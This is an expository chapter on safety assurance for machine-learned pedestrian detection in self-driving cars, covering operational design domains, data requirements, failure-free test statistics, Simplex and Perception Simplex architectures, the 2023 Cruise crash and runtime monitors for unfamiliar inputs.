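Every requirement on a learned component depends on assumptions about where, when and among whom the system will operate. The software in the Tempe crash, for example, could not assign a goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it predicted paths less accurately for people who crossed elsewhere. Engineers record these assumptions as the operational design domain. They must then make sure the data reflects that domain, because a detector trained without images of rain may well fail in the rain.

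### What belongs in the domain

J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE, defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving automation system. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) apply the definition to a self-driving car that approaches a crossing on a British road, in daylight and variable weather. To keep the example concrete, they assume that nobody steps into the road anywhere else.

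Excluding a condition from the operating range reduces the data and tests needed, but only if the car can detect when the condition holds. The hypothetical pedestrian brake can switch itself off above 50 km/h because the car measures its own speed. Snow is harder to recognise, and a component that looks for it will make some mistakes. An assumption about other people's behaviour, such as that pedestrians use the crossing, does not restrict the system as a speed limit does, because the car cannot control what people do. A real product would have to handle people who cross elsewhere.

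### Breaking the domain into scenarios

The description "town streets, day and night, dry or rainy" is too coarse to guide image collection. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends starting with a catalogue of scenarios that together cover the whole domain. For the pedestrian braking system, engineers could build this catalogue from five properties of the scene.

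| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night with street lighting, unlit night |
| Rain | None, light, heavy |
| Occlusion | In plain view, hidden up to the waist, half hidden from the side |
| Posture | Standing, walking, sitting or crouching |
| Mobility aid | None, stick or walking frame, wheelchair, mobility scooter |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 scenarios. The engineers can delete the impossible ones, such as a person walking in a wheelchair. A reviewer can also spot what the table omits, such as umbrellas, which can hide a person's head and shoulders on the wet nights when the detector is weakest.

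*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) points out that collecting test data for every real situation is infeasible. One of the measures it uses instead is k-projection coverage. With k set to 2, this is the share of all pairs of values, such as heavy rain with a wheelchair, that occur somewhere in the data. The five properties give 115 pairs, and 16 well-chosen pictures could cover them all if every combination were possible. Full coverage of pairs is therefore a weak requirement. Measuring it reveals missing combinations but not how well the detector handles them. Software can also propose the pictures that would raise coverage most, but someone has to filter the proposals because they may include unrealistic combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

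Sahu and Carlan enlarged the test sets for two components, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks in images. Both components then scored worse, as intended, because the new data exposed weaknesses. Their procedure favours data that lower the score, so the drop does not show how often such cases occur in real traffic.

### Training examples as a specification

The National Academies report treats a learned component's training examples as its specification, and adds that this specification will always be incomplete. Salay and Czarnecki objected to this incompleteness. The training algorithm fills in what the examples leave unspecified, so safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples gets an output between theirs.

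Suppose the training data show a man at 10 metres and at 20 metres, and the detector gives both pictures a score of 0.9. At 15 metres the score should be close to 0.9, but a neural network could still drop to 0.2 there. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, proposes searching for such dips. For two neighbouring examples $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a model $f$, the search looks for the largest gap between the model's output and a straight line:

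$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\bigl|\,f(\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2)-[\alpha f(x_1)+(1-\alpha)f(x_2)]\,\bigr|$$

In the example, the gap at 15 metres is 0.7. The developers then obtain a correctly labelled picture for that distance, retrain the model and repeat the search until they find no more failures. They have to interpolate quantities such as distance or walking speed, because blending the pixels of two photographs would produce a double exposure instead of a picture of a man at 15 metres. Dietterich warns that the available search methods may not scale.

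Developers also need to estimate how many examples to collect. They can train the model on growing amounts of data and plot its accuracy as a learning curve. If the detector misses 4% of people after training on 2,000 sequences and 2% after training on 8,000, the fourfold increase in data has halved the misses. If that trend continues, reaching the car's target of 0.5% would take 128,000 sequences. The manufacturer may decide that adding a radar is cheaper than collecting that much data.

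### Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate

Gauerhof and colleagues derive 14 requirements on data from their crossing example and group them under four desired properties. The table gives one testable requirement per property for the invented brake. The numbers are illustrative, except for the 10% tolerance, which comes from their list.

| Property | Meaning | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
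| Relevant | The data resemble what the system will receive in its domain | Every picture comes from the car's own camera model, mounted behind a windscreen, on a town street without snow |
| Complete | The data include every condition in the domain | Every possible pair of values in the scenario table occurs with at least 50 different people |
| Balanced | No class or feature has too few examples compared with the others | Each of the four kinds of light accounts for at least 15% of the sequences |
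| Accurate | The labels are right | Every box drawn around a person contains the whole person and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would |

The camera requirement guards against an easily overlooked distribution shift. Developers often use public datasets, whose images may have been taken with lenses that distort shapes or darken corners differently from the lens in the car. Such a dataset can be irrelevant even if it includes plenty of rain.

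The rule allows less error in boxes that are too small than in boxes that are too large. This makes sense for a braking system that estimates distance from a person's height in the picture. If the detector learns to cut off a woman's feet and the box loses a tenth of her height, she seems to be 16 metres away when she is 14.4 metres away, and the car brakes late. If the box is 10% too tall, she seems to be 13.1 metres away, and the car brakes early.

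Balancing a dataset across conditions conflicts with the proposal by Kuwajima and colleagues that test data should reflect how often each condition occurs. If only 5% of encounters happen on rainy nights, a realistic dataset contains few of them, and training tends to favor accuracy on sunny days over accuracy on rainy nights. A balanced dataset counters this tendency, but the average error on it no longer predicts the error on the road. Developers can resolve the conflict by balancing the data and then weighting the result for each scenario by how often that scenario occurs in traffic.

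Several of the requirements that Gauerhof and colleagues list are not testable as written. The data must include a "sufficient range" of environmental factors, pedestrians, distances and occlusion, but the requirements don't specify what range is sufficient, which is the hardest decision.

### What practitioners say about specifying data

Engineers in industry describe the same difficulty. In *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most worked at five companies, from a start-up to a large telecommunications firm, and two were academic researchers with industrial experience. The interviewees included function developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager. Heyn and colleagues sorted the interviewees' statements into 17 themes in six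 groups.

Six interviewees said that requirements on data variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Three said that an unclear operating domain made the data hard to specify, and five found little suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. One of them observed that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but none for software.

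Runtime monitors, which check a model while it is in use, raised similar problems. Five interviewees had trouble choosing what to measure and what threshold should trigger an alarm. Four said they could see only the model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not disclose more. A monitor can also reject correct detections, and it uses some of a car's limited computing power. Heyn and colleagues suggest deriving monitors from data requirements. For instance, if training images must have a minimum brightness, a monitor can raise an alarm when the camera's images fall below it.

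Ten interviews can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Heyn and colleagues also surveyed six specialists, who all agreed that requirements research should find better ways to specify variety, context and data selection. This is weak support because the six came from a meeting of a research project on these kinds of requirements. In *Identifying and managing data quality requirements*, Pradhan, Heyn and Knauss (2023) also see no accepted process for defining data quality and testing it continuously, but two of these three researchers worked on the interview study too.

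Dey and Lee's 2023 evidence-driven framework addresses the lack of agreement about data. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe it as a three-layer framework with a verifiable template, meant for the several groups that must settle data requirements together. If the hazard is that the car does not stop for a wheelchair user on a wet night, such a template might require 600 sequences of different wheelchair users on wet streets, with a second team to count them and check the labels. Whoever fills in the template must choose and justify that number, because the template cannot supply it.

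*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes developing the requirements for data, model and system together, and using failures to explore alternatives. If a pedestrian detector keeps missing people under umbrellas, for example, the engineers can collect more data on such cases, choose another model or lower the vehicle's permitted speed in rain, whereas a data team working alone would probably consider only the first option.

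### How reliable the labels are

Requiring accurate labels assumes that people can label consistently. In the web-page experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, the two rounds of labeling agreed 81% of the time. We can estimate a rough error rate from this by supposing that there are only two possible labels and that a person picks the wrong one with probability $e$, independently each time. The two rounds then agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which equals 0.81 when $e$ is about 11%.

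Even a low rate of labelling errors matters for a pedestrian detector. If 1% of the labels in the test data are wrong, a perfect detector appears to fail in 1% of encounters, twice the rate the safety goal allows. Errors that the labellers share with the detector do more harm because they hide real failures. If both miss a man in a dark coat, the picture counts as an empty street that the detector judged correctly.

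Kulesza and colleagues developed a structured labelling tool that made people's labels more consistent. A written rule that a dismounted cyclist counts as a pedestrian would do the same. Labelling people who are hidden from view requires another method, such as staging the scene so that the testers know where everyone is standing.

### How many trials without a failure are enough

The requirement for the brake allows one failure in 200 encounters, or 0.5%. Suppose a test of $n$ independent encounters produces no failure at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The testers look for the rate at which a clean run would be a 5% coincidence:

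$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. After $n$ failure-free trials, the testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 95% describes the test procedure, since a detector with a failure rate of $3/n$ or higher would pass at most one time in 20. For the brake, 300 failure-free encounters support a rate below 1%, and 600 support the required 0.5%.

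Even a detector that fails in only 0.1% of encounters, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 600 encounters and so not passing the test. The testers then need a larger test, planned in advance. If that test allows one failure, it must include about 950 encounters to support the same claim.

The trials must also resemble encounters on the road and be independent of each other, so 600 crossings by the same 20 actors do not count as 600 trials. If the developers retrain the detector on the encounters it failed, they need new data to test it again. Passing the same test would no longer support the claim, because the detector has learned from that test.

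### The cost of rare scenarios

The 600 encounters support a claim about the mixture of conditions in the test, not about each condition separately. Suppose a wheelchair user on an unlit street in the rain appears in one frame in 10,000. To find 300 such frames by random sampling, the team needs about 3 million frames. If the team samples only one frame every ten seconds, to limit repeated views of the same person, that takes more than 8,000 hours of driving. The 300 examples would still support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and only if they showed 300 different encounters.

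Requiring 600 encounters for each of the 432 scenarios would take 259,200 encounters, even if every scenario were equally easy to find. Engineers therefore have to prioritize the more hazardous scenarios and accept weaker evidence for the others. The evidence tends to be weakest for the people who are least often on the street, so rarity is also a source of bias.

### Collecting and simulating scenarios on purpose

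Random collection is wasteful because almost none of the 3 million frames show what the team needs. The team can instead choose the scenarios first and then produce data for them. For example, it can invite wheelchair users to a test track and turn on sprinklers, or simulate the street and vary the light, the rain and the person's position.

Dietterich reports on AdvSim, a method that starts from recorded traffic and changes the movements of other vehicles to make a simulated self-driving system perform as badly as possible. The changes increased collisions by 376%. After the developers added the difficult cases to the training data, the system collided in 17.7% of cases, far above the rate in normal driving because the search selects cases likely to cause failures. He also cites a study of a runway-detection system in which a targeted search placed 57.2% of its samples in regions where the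 system failed, compared with 0.6% for random sampling.

To estimate risk from such results, testers have to correct for how the scenarios were selected. They weight each failure by $P(s)/Q(s)$, where $P(s)$ is the probability of scenario $s$ on the road and $Q(s)$ is its probability in the simulator. If the wheelchair scenario makes up one in 10,000 encounters on the road and one in ten in the simulator, a failure in it counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

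This calculation needs an estimate of $P(s)$ from real traffic. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) could help, as it classifies real pedestrian crossings by comparing them with a dictionary of synthetic ones. The other weakness is the simulation. Simulated rain may lack the glare of headlights on a wet windscreen, so a detector trained on it can fail in real rain. Some of the 600 encounters therefore have to take place outdoors.

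### The scenarios nobody listed

The approach depends on a list of scenarios, and nobody can list them all. A carnival costume does not fit any of the five properties in the scenario table, so the data could meet every requirement and the detector could still overlook a person wearing one. The National Academies report acknowledges that it is hard to anticipate how novelty will enter a domain, and that developers cannot check before deployment whether their data vary in all the ways that matter.

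Engineers can try to extend the list of things a dataset must cover. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) automatically gathered existing knowledge about the concept "pedestrian" and used it to decide what to add to standard datasets. In their evaluation, this met accuracy requirements better than brute-force learning. The method can find umbrellas and crutches, which people have often described, but it is less likely to find something that few have written about.

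The National Academies report also suggests that several teams draw up requirements independently, and treats agreement between them as a good sign. The overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of what is missing, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team lists 40 hazardous scenarios and another lists 50, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 between them, so about 30 are missing. But engineers with the same training tend to think of the same situations. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so close agreement may only mean that both teams missed the same scenarios.

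Any remaining data has to be collected while the system is in use. When cars on the road encounter something new, such as a pedestrian in a costume, the manufacturer can collect pictures of it, retrain the detector and test it again. This protects later pedestrians, but not the first one dressed that way.

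## System architectures that limit the harm of a wrong prediction

Pedestrians need protection even when a detector fails to recognise them, as it might the first time it encounters someone in a carnival costume. Engineers can provide this protection through the system's architecture, or how its parts fit together. A system can use a part that nobody can verify if a simpler, verified part can override it in time to prevent harm.

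In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any. A checker then reads the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. This works because checking whether a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

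### The Simplex architecture

Sha's Simplex architecture relies on checking whether a system could still recover after carrying out a command. A car's computer can check this, even though it usually cannot check whether the command is the best one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. Researchers have since applied it to learned controllers.

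*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module that work together.

1. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If the high-assurance controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the module passes the command on.
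4. Otherwise the module discards the command and hands control to the high-assurance controller.
5. Once the system is safe and stable again, the module can switch back.

Let $R$ be the set of states from which the verified, high-assurance controller can keep the system safe from then on. Engineers call it the recoverable region. If $x$ is the present state, $u$ the proposed command and $f(x,u)$ the state that follows, the switching condition is

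$$\text{accept } u \text{ only if } f(x,u)\in R$$

If the prediction is uncertain, every state that could follow must lie in $R$. A system that starts in $R$ never leaves it, because accepted commands lead to states in $R$ and the verified controller keeps the system there. This holds regardless of the quality of the learned controller.

Suppose the invented car also has a learned controller for its speed, and a wall stands ahead. The verified controller only brakes, at 7 m/s² after half a second. At a speed $v$ and a distance $d$ from the wall, the car is in the recoverable region if

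$$d \ge 0.5\,v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 7}$$

At 40 km/h, this gives a stopping distance of 14.4 metres. The decision module checks ten times a second. If the learned controller proposes holding the speed when the car is 15.7 metres from the wall, the car would be 14.6 metres away at the next check. That is enough to stop, so the module accepts the command. If the controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the car would also be 14.6 metres away but would need 14.8 metres to stop, so the module rejects the command and the car brakes.

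The Boeing 777 applies the same principle without machine learning. Sha reports that its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software not corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software always run on time. For instance, a crashed neural network must not occupy the processor that the braking program needs.

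The hardest task is usually to find $R$. A simple formula gives a stopping distance, but there is none for the recoverable states of a drone in gusty wind. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups the methods by when the calculation takes place. Engineers can derive algebraic conditions in advance, which need little computation during use but may cover only the next control step. They can store an approximation of the region, which also needs little computation but is cautious, so the system switches earlier than necessary. Or the system can calculate during operation which states are recoverable, which is less cautious but takes computing time. Some designs that do this revert to a stored safe manoeuvre if the time runs out.

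Some methods also require knowledge of the primary controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) discusses one that needs a Lyapunov function for that controller, a quantity that shrinks as the system settles. Such a function is hard to find for a learned controller. Simplex therefore complements earlier stages. In the scheme in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing gives the monitor known failure modes and thresholds, and formal verification gives it the constraints to enforce.

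### Checkers and redundant sensors

A checker can also compare an output with a fixed rule, without predicting any future state. The sepsis model that McDermid and Jia examined often jumped between the lowest and highest dose of a drug, and a few lines of code could block such a jump. The patient still needs a dose, so blocking the output is useful only if something else, here a clinician, can supply one. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) recommend such "safety cage" architectures for neural networks in cars, after a literature review and workshops with Swedish automotive experts.

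A checker can only reject outputs that the detector produces, so it can't help if the detector misses a man in a dark coat. The car needs a second source of information, such as a radar, and a rule for combining the two. Suppose the camera misses one person in 200 and the radar misses one in 50, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the camera causes one false alarm per 1,000 hours and the radar causes four.

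| Rule | People missed | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 200 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Brake if either sensor reports a person | 1 in 10,000 | 5 per 1,000 hours |
| Brake only if both do | 1 in 40 | Almost never |

Neither rule for combining the sensors improves both columns. The figure of one in 10,000 holds only if the sensors fail independently, and they might not on a wet night. Two identical cameras running the same model would help much less, because they would tend to miss the same people.

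### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide an integrity level between redundant parts, a method called ASIL decomposition. A level D requirement can become two requirements at level B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. Level C can likewise become B and A, or C and quality management. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the parts must be sufficiently independent.

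If the pedestrian brake has integrity level C, the manufacturer could assign that level to a radar with conventional software and develop the learned detector under ordinary quality management. This is attractive because methods the standard requires, such as source code review, do not work on a neural network, as Borg and colleagues point out. But the radar must be good enough to protect pedestrians without the camera. The split also covers only the hazard of failing to brake. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, either can cause needless braking, so the detector keeps the full integrity level for that hazard.

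Aviation has a comparable division of levels. In Sha's example, the autopilot meets the highest software level, A, but takes its steering commands from a flight guidance system that is too complex to meet any level above C. The flight control system as a whole must still meet level A.

### Why perception is harder to check than control

In the wall example, the decision module had the correct distance to the wall. On the road, that information comes from perception. If the learned detector misses a person and the decision module relies on the same detector, the module treats the road as empty and accepts every command, so the car can hit the person even if the module's logic is flawless.

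The module therefore needs its own way of finding people. Because "pedestrian" has no complete specification, nobody can write a simple, verified program for the task, and a second neural network would be as hard to verify as the first. The shortcut for the sorted list doesn't work here either, because confirming that a picture contains no pedestrian is about as hard as finding one.

### Detecting obstacles instead of pedestrians

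*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) keeps the learned detector for normal driving and adds a conventional obstacle detector as a monitor to catch obstacles the learned detector misses. This gives the monitor the easier task of detecting obstacles instead of pedestrians, an approach Salay and Czarnecki had already suggested.

The reason that the monitor needs no categories is simple set theory. Let $O_1,\dots,O_M$ be the areas that the obstacles occupy and $x_t$ the car's position at time $t$. Then

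$$x_t\notin O_i \text{ for every } i \;\Longleftrightarrow\; x_t\notin O_1\cup\dots\cup O_M$$

The car can avoid a collision using only the combined area, without identifying which part of it is a pedestrian. The monitor must measure the distance to each obstacle to within a known error and locate the line on the road that the car must not cross.

The monitor uses a lidar, which sends out a vertical stack of laser beams. On a flat road, a line joining the points where neighbouring beams land is almost level. The line rises steeply where the beams hit an obstacle, and the program treats a change of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues use this geometry to derive a bound of the form $y \ge ax+b$, where $y$ is the obstacle's height, $x$ is its distance, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar. The program always detects an obstacle that satisfies the bound, as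 long as the beams return, the obstacle is wide enough and at least one beam hits the road in front of it.

A guaranteed detection range also gives a maximum safe speed. If $D$ is the distance available for stopping, $a_{max}$ the deceleration and $L$ the longest delay, then

$$v_{safe}=\sqrt{(a_{max}L)^2+2a_{max}D}-a_{max}L$$

For the simulated car, this came to 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres in clear air. The invented car has a longer delay and weaker brakes, so with the same 21 metres it could travel at 50 km/h on a wet street, but only if the rain did not shorten the lidar's range. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts that range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

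The calculation assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the measured worst cases for the monitor's two steps add up to 48 milliseconds. A guarantee should use the worst case, although doing so would lower the safe speed only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s.

### How well Perception Simplex works

Bansal and colleagues ran the obstacle detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public dataset released by the robotaxi company Waymo. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of them as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had detected in two pieces, so they found no real misses.

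The same vehicles appear frame after frame, so these trials are not independent and provide much weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would. If they were independent, the rule of $3/n$ would put the miss rate below 0.04%. The test also excluded obstacles too close for a beam to reach the road in front of them. For the roof lidar, that means anything within 6.7 metres, so a real car would need additional sensors lower down.

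In simulation, researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the monitored car's path and deleted it from the learned detector's output. At starting speeds below the calculated limit, the monitored car's results matched those of a car that braked fully from the first moment. Above the limit, the monitored car collided more often than the car that braked immediately. This supports the calculation, but only for stationary vehicles.

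Perception Simplex's guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road. The monitor also intervenes only if the learned detector has missed the obstacle. If the learned software detects a deer and steers towards it, the monitor leaves the software in control, because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into another car. Perception Simplex might not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Uber's software had detected an object there but mispredicted its path.

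### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A monitor that cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in may brake for a parked car that the vehicle would safely pass. Lane detection would help, but it is usually a learned function, and safety standards keep unverified information out of the safety part. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when the safety part can safely use such information.

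The analysis models the software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread from one function to another. The monitor may use a learned function only if no path connects that function with the learned obstacle detector in either direction. In this design, the monitor can use lane detection but not an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and its monitor. The monitor also cannot use functions that depend on the detector's output, such as the route planner, because these would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

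Under this condition, if only the obstacle detector fails, the car remains as safe as with Perception Simplex. The cost appears when lane detection fails as well. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error leads to a system failure, $f_2$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the monitor. When both functions fail, the probabilities of a system failure for Perception Simplex, Synergistic Simplex and the learned software alone are, from left to right,

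$$f_1 \;\le\; f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3 \;\le\; f_1+f_2-f_1f_2$$

With illustrative values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the results are 0.30, 0.44 and 0.65. The paper calls the additional risk marginal and excludes it from the guarantee. Whether it is marginal depends on how often lanes and obstacles become hard to see at the same time, as they may in heavy rain.

The monitor can also respond to a dangerous plan by sending its constraints to the learned software and requesting a new plan. It then brakes only if the new plan is unsafe too.

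The researchers tested the lane information in the driving simulator CARLA, running each combination of system and scenario ten times. In every run, the learned software failed to react to a stationary obstacle.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
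| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

The lane information therefore removed most of the needless stops. In a separate simulator, the version that requests a new plan completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in the lane. These results are encouraging, but the setting was easy, with daylight, clear weather, no other traffic, working sensors and correct lane detection. The two flows of information have not yet run together in one system.

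### The fallback as a source of hazards

All of these designs need a safe action to switch to. Engineers often call the state this action leads to a minimal-risk condition, which for a car usually means standing still. Some risk remains, because a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a collision. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the 777 needs a second controller that keeps it flying.

A monitor that raises too many false alarms can cancel out its own benefit. The invented car's failures to brake cause one serious injury per 500,000 hours. Suppose a monitor prevents all these failures but stops the car needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and one in 500 of these stops causes a rear-end collision with a serious injury. The rate is still one serious injury per 500,000 hours, although different people are injured.

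A milder response can reduce this problem. The National Academies report recommends that a car slow down and approach when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, since the vision system may then get a better view. At night the car could also turn up its headlights. Engineers should test the fallback as thoroughly as normal driving. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes introducing faults on purpose and measuring how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes.

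### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided. The decisive error came afterwards, when the taxi classified its own impact with the pedestrian as a side-impact collision and so pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*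 lists three underlying errors from the analysis: the system failed to locate the pedestrian, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position.

Pulling over after a minor scrape is a sensible fallback because it clears the lane. It is safe only if nobody is under the car or right beside it, and the taxi's software was wrong about that. In Simplex terms, the system chose an action that was safe for a state it was not in. A simpler rule would keep the car still after any impact with a person until someone has checked around and under it. This rule needs exceptions, such as when the car is on a railway crossing, but it depends less on perception when perception is most doubtful.

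Cruise commissioned the investigation. Koopman (2024) describes the published document as two reports, a legal report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. These are reasons to be more cautious about the account of who knew what than about the sequence of the crash, which Cruise had little to gain from inventing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting on the morning after the crash.

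### The human as fallback

Many systems rely on a person to take over when the automation fails. Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. In his example of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery, the patient is untrusted, so the pump must remain safe whatever she does. When a driver serves as the fallback, however, safety depends on her taking over, and an engineer cannot prove that she will.

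The driver also needs time to respond. At 50 km/h, the car travels 13.9 metres a second. If a driver who has been looking elsewhere takes three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, the car needs 54 metres to stop, compared with 19 metres with automatic braking. A warning given when a pedestrian is 19 metres away therefore comes too late for the driver to stop. Automation complacency, as in the Tempe crash, can slow the driver's response further.

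People are a better fallback for problems that develop slowly. If snow begins to fall, the hypothetical car can warn its driver well before the automatic brake becomes unreliable, and she can slow down. When someone steps into the road, the roles have to be reversed, with the driver as the capable but unverified controller and the automatic brake as her backup. Because the brake contains a learned detector, it needs its own verified monitor.

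## Runtime monitors for unfamiliar inputs and doubtful outputs

A lidar that detects obstacles can check the pedestrian detector independently. Another kind of runtime monitor checks the detector's input images, internal values and reported positions for signs that something is wrong. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and the car switches to its fallback. This kind of monitor may need no extra sensor, but it has to evaluate the detector without ground truth about whether anyone is on the road.

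### Three questions with different answers

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they look for. A domain monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, usually with fixed rules about speed, position or weather. A novelty monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. An error monitor looks for signs that a particular output is wrong. The paper calls this out-of-model-scope detection. The three monitors can give different results for the invented car.

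| Situation | Inside the domain? | Like the training data? | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man crosses in plain view on a dry day; the car is doing 60 km/h | No, the limit is 50 km/h | Yes | Right |
| Someone crosses in a carnival costume | Yes | No | Wrong |
| A woman carries a transparent umbrella, which no training picture shows | Yes | No | Right |
| A man in a dark coat crosses on a wet night | Yes | Yes | Wrong |

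Engineers can write and verify the rules of a domain monitor much as they would any other software. The other two kinds of monitor usually have to learn what is normal from data, so they can be wrong in ways nobody foresaw.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Researchers often test monitors by mixing ordinary test pictures with pictures from another source and counting how many of the foreign ones the monitor finds. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that a monitor's real job is to reject wrong outputs. For a model $f$, they define the scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

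$$D_f=\{x \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. The scope depends on the model, so it changes whenever the developers retrain the model. The scope also has a clear boundary, unlike the set of unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is hard to say at which step the pictures became unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every picture after the first step would discard four right answers for each wrong one.

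They then tested how much a perfect novelty monitor would help in 54 combinations of data and model. They could simulate one because they knew where every picture came from. The easiest cases used pictures of things the model had never learned to name, so any answer was wrong. Even there, the monitor missed more than 7% of the model's errors in the median case, because the model also erred on familiar pictures. The results were worse for altered brightness, blur and deliberate attacks.

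The gap could be far larger on the road, because the result depends on what share of the pictures are unfamiliar. Suppose a model is wrong on 6% of familiar pictures and on all unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty monitor catches 94% of the errors if half the pictures are unfamiliar, but 14% if one in a hundred is.

Guérin and colleagues studied whole-image classification, which is simpler than finding a pedestrian in a street, but their argument doesn't depend on the task. It implies that novelty monitors have a narrower use, as protection against conditions for which developers have no examples of errors to learn from.

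### Distance and reconstruction scores

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel tells a monitor little, since moving the same man two metres to the left changes thousands of pixels. A distance score uses the features instead, meaning the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that the detector computes internally for a picture $x$. The developers store the features of the training pictures. In use, the monitor measures how far the new picture lies from its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour $x_{(k)}$:

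$$s(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

Suppose 99% of ordinary pictures held back from training score below 0.8. If the developers set the alarm threshold at 0.8, they accept alarms on 1% of ordinary pictures. A picture of a costumed pedestrian that scores 1.3 would also raise an alarm.

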